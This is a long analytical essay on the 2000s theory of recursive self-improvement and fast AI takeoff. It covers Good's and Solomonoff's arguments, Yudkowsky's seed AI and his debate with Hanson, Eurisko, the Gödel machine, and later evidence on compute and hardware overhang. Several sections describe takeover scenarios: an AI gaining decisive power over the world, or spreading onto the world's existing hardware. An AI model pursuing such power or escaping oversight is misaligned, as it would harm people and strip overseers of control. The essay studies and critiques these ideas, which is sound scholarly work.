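# The 2000s picture of recursive self-improvement and fast AI takeoff, and its influence on AI safety thinking

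## What the picture claimed and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. Mathematicians and computer scientists have speculated about it since the 1950s. In the 2000s, one version of the idea, in which improvement was faster and more concentrated than in earlier versions, became a starting point for research on AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, did the most to develop it. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he founded in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

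In the simplest version of the scenario, a handful of programmers with ordinary computers work out how general intelligence functions and write a program that can understand and change its own code. The program makes itself a somewhat better programmer. It can then find improvements its makers had missed, which make it better again. Within weeks, possibly hours, it has surpassed every human, before anyone else has had time to react. The program can then pursue its goals against any opposition, so the future depends entirely on the goals those few programmers gave it at the start.

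The "takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years or longer. "Foom" is the informal name for a fast takeoff inside a single project. The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect that far outdoes the most capable people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgment and dealing with others.

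### Good's argument and its precursors

The core argument long predates the institute. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*,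 quotes this condition, which many others leave out.

Good said little about why a machine that can design something better than people can design could also design something better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the argument. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than the best one people can design. Because people designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best they can design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. Similar reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

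This argument establishes less than readers often assume. Intelligence could rise with every redesign and still stay below a fixed limit. If the first redesign gains ten points on some scale, the next five, and the next two and a half, with each gain half the last, the total gain never reaches twenty. The argument also sets no timescale. Chalmers required only that superintelligence follow within decades, and he allowed that disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the process. A later reply to Good on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used computer chess as a counterexample. Over more than thirty years, computing capacity and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially, while the chess ratings of the best programs rose linearly. The logarithmic rating scale weakens this counterexample, because each extra hundred points multiplies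 the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor. But the example does show that whether growth is exponential or linear depends on what one measures, and Good's argument doesn't specify a measure.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces a version of the intelligence explosion to an earlier paper by Good, from 1959. It also quotes Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Its timeline includes a 1966 prediction by a writer named Cade that intelligent machines would end in the domination of the Earth by "a single supreme central authority". Cade thought that building one would take a major national effort. The idea of a single winner is thus about as old as Good's later paper, and in this early version a superpower would build the winning machine.

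### Solomonoff's equations and Vinge's deadline

Good offered no rate of growth. Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, supplied one. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, compared AI with the whole community of computer scientists, where Good had compared it with one clever person. (The institute's own writers later set the bar even higher: Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined the explosion by systems that far surpass humanity as a whole.)

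In Solomonoff's model c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with 1 as its human size. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Two equations link them:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows each year by whatever computing power that year's money buys. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that a community of human size doubles computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R for the community's size, c. Because the growth rate depends on the square of c, c reaches infinity at a definite date, whereas growth in proportion to c would be exponential and stay finite at every date. If R is 1, which is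 enough money to buy a second community's worth of machines in one year at the starting price, c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth 21.5.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, since they assume that computing costs keep falling exponentially. He predicted instead that the community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. Before that, he allowed about ten years to get from the first machine with human problem-solving ability to a machine workforce as large as the human one. His takeoff therefore lasts about two decades, which is slow by later standards. He thought the main bottleneck was the earlier step of finding a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from one to fifty years.

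In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it, which were computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biology. He expected progress after that to be an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and could offer only analogies for what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. The 2000s picture has the same timescale, but Vinge gave no calculation for it. He differed from the later picture on hardware, because he expected the software to take many false starts and so thought intelligent machines would probably come only after computers substantially more powerful than the brain. He also thought no single party could opt out, because each advance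 gave such a large competitive advantage that a ban would only hand it to someone else.

### What Yudkowsky added

Yudkowsky's first version, in a 1996 online essay, resembled Solomonoff's model but left out money. It assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are themselves programs, each doubling also halves the time they need for the next one. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson (1996), an economist who became Yudkowsky's most persistent critic, replied on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the doubling needed a more detailed argument. Yudkowsky (1998) conceded much of this, writing that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue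 forever. He thought the real event would be faster, because the illustration ignored nanotechnology and counted only gains in speed, not gains in intelligence. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's forecast of a singularity by 2021 rested on the same hardware trends and that Yudkowsky later dropped both.

Over the next decade, a program that works on its own design replaced the hardware curve. Good had described machines designing other machines, whereas Yudkowsky described a single "seed AI" that rewrites the code it runs on, so it can improve without anyone building a new computer. Yudkowsky also made the consequences for power explicit. Burden quotes his "default scenario" for the institute, in which the first self-modifying AI beyond human level has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky called this an unavoidable, direct consequence of how fast self-improvement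 could run, and concluded that the open question was what the AI would choose to do with the power. He has since declared most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, but this part of the picture survived.

The claim had reached its mature form by late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated it at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in capability over weeks or hours, while Hanson expected growth spread across many parties. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

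### Three schools of the singularity

People in these years were more likely to associate "singularity" with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 bestseller predicted it for 2045. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the different ideas about the singularity apart. He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one, in an essay that MIRI (2007) published on its blog.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which can be used to predict when a given technology will arrive. Vinge belongs to the event horizon school. Its core claim is that minds beyond the human level will make the future stranger than any forecast. Its strong claim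 is that the future will be wholly unpredictable, since predicting a smarter mind would require being as smart. Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop "goes FOOM" like a chain of nuclear fissions, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

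As in nuclear fission, the outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average. If that number is 0.9, a single improvement starts a chain of about ten and the process dies out. If it is above 1, the process grows until something stops it. The speed of growth depends on the time between one improvement and the next. Yudkowsky argued that once AIs did the designing, progress would run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

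All three core claims can be true together, but the strong versions contradict each other. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 assumes that smarter designers would not change the pace of design. The versions also differ in how much warning people would get. If progress follows Kurzweil's curves, people can see the date coming and prepare for it. Yudkowsky's version caused much more alarm because it resembles a chain reaction, where what happens just below the critical point gives little sign of what happens just above it.

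### Why insight looked like the obstacle

The picture also owes a lot to the state of AI research when it took shape, around 2003. No method then worked well at anything resembling general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Speech recognition and spam filtering each used their own techniques, and success in one area rarely carried over to another. Neural networks were small, and most researchers had moved on to other methods.

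Faster machines did not seem to help. According to Burden, the computation used to train leading AI systems doubled about every two years between 1960 and 2012, a more than millionfold increase by 2003. If a million times the computing power had not produced a program with common sense, it was natural to conclude that people did not know what to program. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues still suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and they described the software bottleneck as the predominant view in the field. The philosopher Chalmers likewise wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, in a paper that grew out of an invitation to speak at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit.

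The belief that AI was missing a key insight was reasonable given the evidence, but it turned out to be at least half wrong. Burden dates the change to 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, a design that was already decades old. In 1965 Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and his guess has held up better than most of what people wrote between then and 2012. Even if an insight was missing, as people assumed in 2003, it did not follow that a small team would find it. Solomonoff had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in 1985, when he complained that too few people were working on general theory.

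### The five claims

Taken apart, the picture of the 2000s consists of five claims:

1. The obstacle to human-level AI is missing insight, which a small team could supply.
2. Existing hardware is enough, so the team needs no unusual amount of computing power.
3. Improvements to the improver compound, and they do so fast enough to carry the program from roughly human level to superintelligence in weeks or less.
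4. The gains stay inside one project. Rivals cannot copy them, buy them or catch up in time.
5. The winner can decide the future, whether the winner is the AI itself or the people whose goals it serves.

These claims are separable, and the earlier writers held some without the others. Good argued for compounding but didn't discuss small teams. Cade believed in a single winner and thought only a nation could afford to be one. If claim 2 is false, improvements may still compound, but only for whoever owns enough computers. If claim 3 is true but claim 4 is false, the whole economy speeds up and no single party ends up in charge. Claim 5 could hold without claim 3, because a project might gain a commanding lead through the work of human researchers alone.

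The faster an AI's improvements to itself compound, the less time rivals have to copy them, so evidence for a slow takeoff also weakens the case for a single winner. Such evidence does not refute that case, because secrecy or a shortage of chips could also keep rivals out.

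## How a program was supposed to improve itself

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, published as a book chapter in 2007) gives the most detailed account of how a seed AI would make improvements to itself. Most of the paper is about the general intelligence that such a program would need before it could start improving itself.

Yudkowsky thought AI had failed so far because researchers kept looking for one simple principle behind intelligence. He believed a mind needs many specialized parts that work together on five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. People would have to build a crude but complete version by hand, and the program could then help refine itself. He described recursive self-improvement as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and so rejected the popular idea that a tiny program could bootstrap itself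 from nothing.

### What a seed AI perceives, changes and tests

Programming is unnatural for people. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to place one pixel at a time. He wanted to give the program a "codic" sense for perceiving code. Just as a person sees a chair rather than patches of brightness, the program would perceive a sorting routine rather than a string of symbols. The sense would cover everything from a simplified teaching language down to the machine code of the program's own processor. Yudkowsky thought an AI with this sense might beat people at programming well before it matched them in general intelligence.

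The first changes would be small, because a weak AI can understand only small pieces of any complex system, including itself. The programmers would therefore give it individual components, along with simple measures of success. For memory, the measures might be how fast the program retrieves a concept and how useful the concept turns out to be. The program could then try a different retrieval algorithm and compare the scores.

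The program's understanding of code would grow in four stages. At first it would work like an optimizing compiler, a tool that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Next it would grasp what a piece of code is for, so it could recognize when two differently built data structures do the same job. It would then learn to connect a measure such as retrieval speed to the algorithm responsible, which would let it invent and test replacements. Finally it would understand how its parts together produce intelligence, and could add a new process that makes the whole system smarter. Yudkowsky stressed that being able to invent an algorithm is different from inventing a better one than the programmers would.

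Each component the AI improves becomes partly its own work, so a later gain in its intelligence may let it improve that component again. While the AI has improved only a few small components, these second-round gains stay small and the programmers do nearly all the important work. In the last stage on Yudkowsky's list, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvements, but the programmers are still better at it or have more time. He ended the list there because AI researchers treated anything further as taboo, but he then named the next steps. The AI matches the programmers, surpasses them, and reaches open-ended self-improvement, where each batch of changes makes it smart enough to find the next batch without human help.

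He admitted to having "no idea" where that point lies or how fast progress would be beyond it. The design therefore gives no support of its own to a takeoff lasting weeks. What it offers is a list of reasons to expect that an AI would be good at the job:

- Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip of 2002 could execute billions of steps in sequence.
- Programs don't get bored or lose track of long tasks.
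- An AI could inspect and change its own workings at every level, whereas people can't observe their own neurons, let alone rewrite them.
- It could absorb new hardware. The human line took about five million years to gain a sixfold increase in prefrontal cortex relative to other primates. With computing power doubling every 18 months, computers gain the same factor in 3.9 years.
- AIs could pass skills and memories to each other directly.

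Yudkowsky's list does not include copying as a separate item, although it later became one of the most important arguments. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) included it in a longer list, compiled from several authors, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Yudkowsky also listed human advantages, including raw computing power far beyond that of any supercomputer of the time.

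He also argued that progress was unlikely to stop at human level. Humans are only the first species smart enough to ask where the limits of intelligence lie, so it would be a strange coincidence if those limits were exactly at our level. He concluded that an AI should not stay near human level for long. The argument is a good reason to think that AI can surpass us, but a weaker reason to think it will do so quickly, since a system could take twenty years to cross the human range without hitting any limit.

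### Evolution, culture and the computer mouse

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky distinguished between weak and strong self-improvement. He was answering the obvious objection that self-improvement is nothing new, since evolution produced brains that were better and better at learning, and people use knowledge to gain more knowledge. In weak self-improvement, a process that stays roughly constant works on a growing stock of material, as natural selection did with genes and human brains do with culture. Each discovery can make others easier, but it doesn't improve the process itself. In strong self-improvement, changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent. He knew of no example of this in nature.

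In *strong and weakly self improving processes*, a mailing-list reply to the AI researcher Eric Baum, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that many of his opinions had changed since the paper. He no longer accepted "complexity" as an explanation of intelligence, because he thought the word couldn't be used to predict anything. He also withdrew the claim that human culture had grown exponentially, saying only that its growth had accelerated. But he still defended the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement.

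Baum saw no real difference between the two. People invented the axiomatic method and passed it on through language, and it made them better thinkers, so in his view culture had already improved the minds doing the improving. Yudkowsky replied that such instructions only make use of a brain that nobody built or can rebuild. A person who hears the advice to try to falsify theories may learn something important about how to think, but carving the same words on a rock does nothing. He added that people can't change the brain's underlying machinery just by thinking, for example by making their neurons run at 200 megahertz.

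I think the difference that remains after this exchange is one of degree. A scientist with algebra, writing and a computer is better at making improvements than one without them, as Baum's argument requires. Yudkowsky is right that these tools don't change the brain's speed, size or basic learning machinery. His later post *Recursion, Magic* (2008), from the debate with Hanson, also fits a difference of degree, because it arranges causes in a tree where changes closer to the root have larger effects.

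Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart never took over the world. Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, planned in the 1960s for a team that would build tools to help it build better tools. Yudkowsky answered that a computer might make someone 10 percent better at certain problems, including some to do with computers, but that people still had to do most of the work of advancing the technology, since a mouse can't design a better mouse. Things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Neither man had measured the gain, but Hanson doubted that it was as low as 10 percent. Yudkowsky replied that only gains people could reinvest in making better tools counted.

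Yudkowsky gave five reasons for sudden jumps in these posts, and recursion was the fourth. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) covers the first three. In a cascade, one development makes different ones possible, as farming led to trade, debt records and writing. A cycle is a cascade that repeats the same step, with its output feeding back in as input. An insight is a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky called the fifth reason "magic", meaning that a smarter mind would probably find routes that people today can't imagine, much as the Victorians failed to imagine nanotechnology. Magic is a reason to be less certain about any forecast, but it doesn't imply a particular speed.

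Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in two posts at the start of December 2008. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* he wrote that a process good at developing other processes, when turned on itself, should either level off or improve explosively ("FOOM"), and that progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. *Hard Takeoff* describes turning the process on itself as closing the loop, and compares it to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He thought a slow takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called a narrow keyhole.

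One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had also said nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, and asked how he could then rule out one that took six months. Yudkowsky replied that an asteroid's exact path may be hard to predict, but it will very probably miss a small target. This assumes that the possible speeds are spread widely and that nothing makes a speed near six months especially likely. But an AI that depends on experiments, factories or human colleagues is tied to human timescales, and the reader made much the same point about the early years of development.

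### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky based his comparison with nuclear fission on the first reactor, an example he also used in a paper on AI and global risk. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor by stacking layers of uranium and graphite under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called k. Fermi had calculated that k would reach the critical value of 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

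On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team pulled out the last control rod in steps. The radiation rose and leveled off after each step except the last, when it kept rising. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, k was then 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, enough for fourteen doublings, which multiply the intensity by about 16,000. With k at 0.9994, each initial split would have started a chain that died out after about 1,700 splits.

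The pile illustrates the threshold well but is a weaker analogy for what happens beyond it. The value of k in a pile depends on its materials, its shape and the position of its rods, and each split is just like the one before. An AI can't apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. It needs a new one each time, as Yudkowsky noted in the post, and it may use up the easy ones first.

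Suppose that each improvement at first leads to 1.2 more, and that this number, k, falls by 5 percent with every round because the remaining improvements are harder to find. The number of improvements per round grows for four rounds, to about one and a half times where it began, and then shrinks, so the process dies out even though k started above the threshold of 1. But k could also rise, if each round makes the AI enough better at research. The comparison with a nuclear pile doesn't show which would happen, because the atoms in a pile don't become harder or easier to split as the reaction goes on.

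Commenters on the original post raised another difference. Fermi had a theory from which he could calculate the number of the layer in advance, but Yudkowsky had no such theory for AI. He suggested only that one could look at a self-improving program as a whole and ask what its average k was.

He did work out one case from software. Suppose an optimizing compiler makes programs 20 percent faster, and someone runs it on itself. The faster compiler can search for more optimizations in the same time, so the second round brings the total gain to 24 percent, the third to 24.8 percent, and so on toward a ceiling of 25 percent. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so k is 0.2, and all the rounds after the first add at most 5 percentage points.

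### Eurisko

The nearest thing to a working seed AI was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. *Recursion, Magic* suggests that it might still have been the most sophisticated self-improving AI in 2008. Eurisko used heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, and some of its heuristics could change other heuristics and themselves. From the rule "investigate extreme cases", for example, it derived "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat spent most of his effort finding a way to write the rules so that a change would produce a usable rule instead of breaking it.

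Eurisko designed computer chips, and fleets of spaceships for the war game Traveller. It became champion without having played a human before. Yudkowsky cautioned in a 2002 paper that the results of Eurisko and its predecessor AM were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. Lenat was also part of the system, because he helped prune the rules. Eventually the improvements stopped leading to enough new improvements, and Lenat could not push the program any further.

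Yudkowsky's explanation was that Eurisko lacked insight. Its changes were either blind mutations or the output of simple rules, so it could search only slowly through an enormous space of possible programs. Lenat concluded instead that programs needed far more knowledge to work with, and turned to Cyc, a huge store of facts that people entered by hand. Eurisko's record fits both explanations. Nobody had access to the source code, and later researchers hardly reused its design, so there was no series of improved versions that might have shown which was right.

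Eurisko is evidence against one simple version of the seed AI idea, that a program can keep improving itself as long as it has access to its own rules. Eurisko had that access, even to the rules for changing rules, and in that respect its loop was more closed than that of human culture. How far a program gets also depends on how good it is at finding changes worth making. The seed AI design leaves that task to a general intelligence that somebody has already built.

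### The Gödel machine

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took the opposite approach and designed a program, the Gödel machine, that doesn't rely on guesswork. It searches for a mathematical proof that some rewrite of its own code would be an improvement, and makes the change only once it has the proof. Yampolskiy groups it with brute-force methods, which in principle go through every possible program up to some length. These methods are certain to find a better program if there is one, but they are hopeless in practice because there are about 10^301 possible programs of just a thousand bits.

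Yampolskiy's survey collects further obstacles, some of which apply to any self-improving program:

- **Testing.** By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has an interesting property, such as being intelligent. This is less of a problem for programs that someone designed for a purpose, but it remains unclear what counts as better. One version may play better chess and another better poker, and a program would also have to test for intelligence above its own.
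- **Trust.** By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't assert that everything it proves is true without becoming inconsistent. A program that relies on proofs therefore has trouble showing that a successor, reasoning in the same way, will stay true to its goal.
- **Delay.** If a change is just as good later as now, a program can prove that it may wait, and go on waiting forever. This is the procrastination paradox.
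- **Errors.** Small bugs that do no harm at first can accumulate over many rewrites, until the program misjudges its own successors or breaks down.

The survey also contains two attempts to show that self-improvement is impossible or nearly worthless. Matt Mahoney proves that the information content of a self-improving program can grow only with the logarithm of the number of rewrites. Yampolskiy argues that if a program can write a successor that solves some problem, then it could already solve that problem itself. Both arguments ignore how long a program takes to find an answer. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine perfect play, yet no one can play perfectly. A program that finds in a second what used to take it a century has become far more capable, even if it has learned nothing new in Mahoney's sense.

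The mathematics doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, but it does show that a program will hardly ever change if it must first prove that each change is an improvement. If it relies on tests instead, as Yudkowsky proposed for the early stages of his seed AI, it will sometimes make itself worse. When Yampolskiy wrote in 2015, he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

### Networks that build their successors

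In 2008, a reader of *Hard Takeoff* made an objection that now looks more accurate than the post. He thought that the code of a real AI would be fairly short and that people would already have optimized it well. The mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients, as in a neural network, and the AI could do little to reorganize them. He wrote that it could still build a better AI, but "the 'self' part might not work".

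This is roughly how things have turned out. The program that runs a large language model is short, and the model's abilities are in billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers can make small edits to these numbers, but neither they nor the models can interpret them well enough to rewrite a model's memory or reasoning the way a programmer rewrites a routine. AI now improves AI the way human researchers do, by writing training code, preparing data, and designing and running experiments for a successor model. Yudkowsky's guess that AI might become unusually good at programming before it was good at everything else looks right, although the skill came from training on huge amounts of human code rather than from a purpose-built codic sense.

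Another reader replied in 2008 that the word "self" is unimportant, because if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether the result is a new version of the old program or a different program. This seems correct for the question of whether improvements can compound, since a chain of models that each help build the next is also a closed loop. Yampolskiy calls the process indirect when people and AI do the work together, and he hesitates to call it self-improvement at all because the people stay the same.

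The difference, however, greatly affects the speed of a takeoff. A seed AI could have swapped one retrieval routine for another and seen the result within seconds. Developers can try a new training method on small models first, but they learn whether it works at full size only after a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

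## Why little computing power was thought to be enough

The second claim in the 2000s picture was that a small team could build a seed AI on computers it already owned or could easily buy, without training runs that occupy thousands of chips. The argument for this began with the idea that a computer as fast as the brain should be fast enough for a human-level mind if somebody writes the right program.

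The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate in the 1990s. He judged that a computer needs about a billion operations per second to match the retina's image processing. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. Bostrom counted synapses, the connections between neurons, and got 10^17 in the 1998 paper that defined superintelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing about 100 times a second, and got 10^16. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the methods in 2020 and thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. The estimates vary so widely mainly because nobody knows how much of what happens at a synapse matters for thinking.

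By any of these figures, a small team at the time had too little computing power to run a mind. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, performed about 10^15 operations per second, and an ordinary desktop computer less than 10^11. Even by Moravec's figure, a team would have needed more than a thousand desktops to equal one brain. The claim that little computing power would be enough therefore also depended on the belief that the brain is wasteful and a well-designed program could do the same thinking with far fewer operations.

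### Slow neurons and wasted effort

Neurons are so slow that anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps that each depend on the one before. The brain makes up for this by doing billions of things at once. Yudkowsky calculated that a 2013 processor could perform about 10^14 dependent steps in a day.

He thought this gave the chip an advantage over the brain. A fast serial machine can simulate a parallel one by working through the parallel steps one at a time, but a slow parallel machine can't speed up a long chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. A builder who can use long chains should therefore need fewer operations in total to get general intelligence.

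Yudkowsky also pointed to how badly people use the computing power they have. A brain with 10^16 operations per second loses to a pocket calculator at multiplication. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 ran on 2.8 billion operations per second, over three million times fewer than that, and was far ahead of the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Groups waste even more. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move, and he won. (Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and he noted that this weakened the evidence substantially.)

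A simple count puts humanity's total computing power at about 10^26 operations per second. Yudkowsky thought an AI could rival humanity with far less, because most people are not scientists, scientists sleep and spend years at school, and nobody can copy a skill from one brain to another. He concluded that the computing power humanity actually applies to the relevant problems might be within easy range of what "a moderately well-funded project could simply buy".

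Chess and multiplication are weak evidence for this conclusion. A chess program is efficient partly because it leaves out everything a brain needs for seeing, speaking and managing daily life. The engineer Jacob Cannell makes a similar point about Go in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell 2023). A tiny program can predict everything that happens on a Go board, so a network gains nothing from growing beyond a modest size. The world outside the board is much harder to predict, so a network keeps benefiting from growth up to a much larger size.

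Yudkowsky was less certain about hardware than the popular image of an AI built in a basement suggests. He thought there was no fixed amount of computing power at which AI becomes possible, because better algorithms do more with each operation. He also couldn't rule out that a large organization would build the first advanced AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start.

### Is the brain already efficient?

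In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell 2023), Cannell disputes the premise that the brain is wasteful. He quotes Yudkowsky's 2021 estimate that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the least energy that physics allows. Yudkowsky attributed this inefficiency to the thousands of ions that brains must pump in and out of each stretch of nerve fiber before it can fire again.

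Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules each. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would reduce this to 10^-19 joules, about one electronvolt. He argues that this is too little for ordinary hardware to perform the operation reliably, since a synapse carries out something like a multiplication, which takes much more energy than flipping a switch. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less, but he expects them to be impractically large, slow or sensitive to errors. He therefore places the brain close to the "Pareto frontier", where a design can't get better in one respect without getting worse in another.

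He also rejects the argument from serial speed. A modern chip has around 100 billion transistors, and a program that runs one step at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. Developers now train AI on graphics processors (GPUs), which do huge numbers of operations in parallel, and the networks they train are shallow and highly parallel, like the brain.

Other writers disputed Cannell's physics, but the more important objection here holds even if his physics is right. One commenter wrote that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A human brain has to fit in a skull and run on some 10 or 20 watts, whereas a data center can use millions of times as much power. Another commenter recalled the comparison that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers.

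I think this reply successfully defends superintelligence, but it means giving up the idea that a small team could build it. If machines surpass people by being enormous, whoever builds them needs enormous hardware. Cannell's argument is strongest against the claim that the necessary hardware is small, which the 2000s picture depended on.

### Hardware overhang

If the missing program arrives late, after decades of computers getting faster, the world will contain far more hardware than one mind needs, and the program can use all of it at once. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. It grows with every year that the software is late, and it would let an AI gain power abruptly even if its design never improved. Yudkowsky relied on it when he predicted that an AI would spread onto existing machines rather than wait for factories to make new chips.

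The size of the overhang depends on how much computation the brain is estimated to do. Cannell credits a high-end GPU with about 10^15 operations per second. In 2024 the company xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 such chips, which by his figure supplies 10^20 operations per second. If a mind needs 10^16, it occupies ten GPUs, and the cluster can run 10,000 minds at human speed. It could instead run 1,000 minds at ten times human speed, if the work divides well among the chips. With Moravec's estimate of 10^14, the cluster can run a million minds at human speed, and with Bostrom's 10^17 it can run a thousand.

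But memory may be the limit, rather than arithmetic. Cannell estimates that the brain stores about 10 terabytes and uses its memory about 10^14 times a second, while a GPU holds 100 gigabytes and manages about 10^12 memory operations a second. By either measure, a mind needs 100 GPUs, so the cluster could run only 1,000 minds. Those minds could still do research without sleeping and share everything they learn.

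The same numbers apply to learning. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^16 operations per second performs about 10^25 by age 32. The cluster could do as many in 28 hours. Developers need this much capacity only while they train a model, and afterwards they can use it to run thousands of copies. This kind of overhang exists even if training takes all of a company's chips. But the spare capacity belongs to the cluster's owner, whereas in the 2000s picture it was spread around the world for any clever program to use.

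Cannell used the training figures to argue that a takeoff within days was unlikely. In 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million high-end GPUs, which combined could perform about 10^26 operations a day. He guessed that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 operations and that each further level would take about ten times more. At the upper end, the first step beyond human level would occupy all of those GPUs for ten days. At the lower end it would take under three hours, so the argument depends heavily on how much computation training requires, which nobody knows. The stock of chips has also grown a lot since he wrote.

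### What developers built instead

The AI systems that eventually showed broad ability needed more hardware than any small team could afford. Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. One of Cannell's high-end GPUs, running nonstop at full speed, would need more than 600 years to do that much computation. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times as much as GPT-4.

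Developers may still have used so much computing power because they lacked better ideas. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this with data on 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in performance came from training compute, how much from techniques that all developers came to share, and how much from each developer's own methods. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences. Below the frontier, technique mattered much more, and some companies could consistently build small models more efficiently than others.

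This result is evidence against the idea that a brilliant small team could overtake everyone else through insight. Good ideas reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, but the models that first reached a new level mostly did so by using more compute. But the result covers only models of broadly the same type, so it can't show how much compute a very different type of program would need.

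### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the computing power a method needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better network designs, training procedures or data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes all of these in the term. If it improves fast enough, a task that needs a data center today will later need only a desktop, and the 2000s claim that little computing power is enough might come true after a delay.

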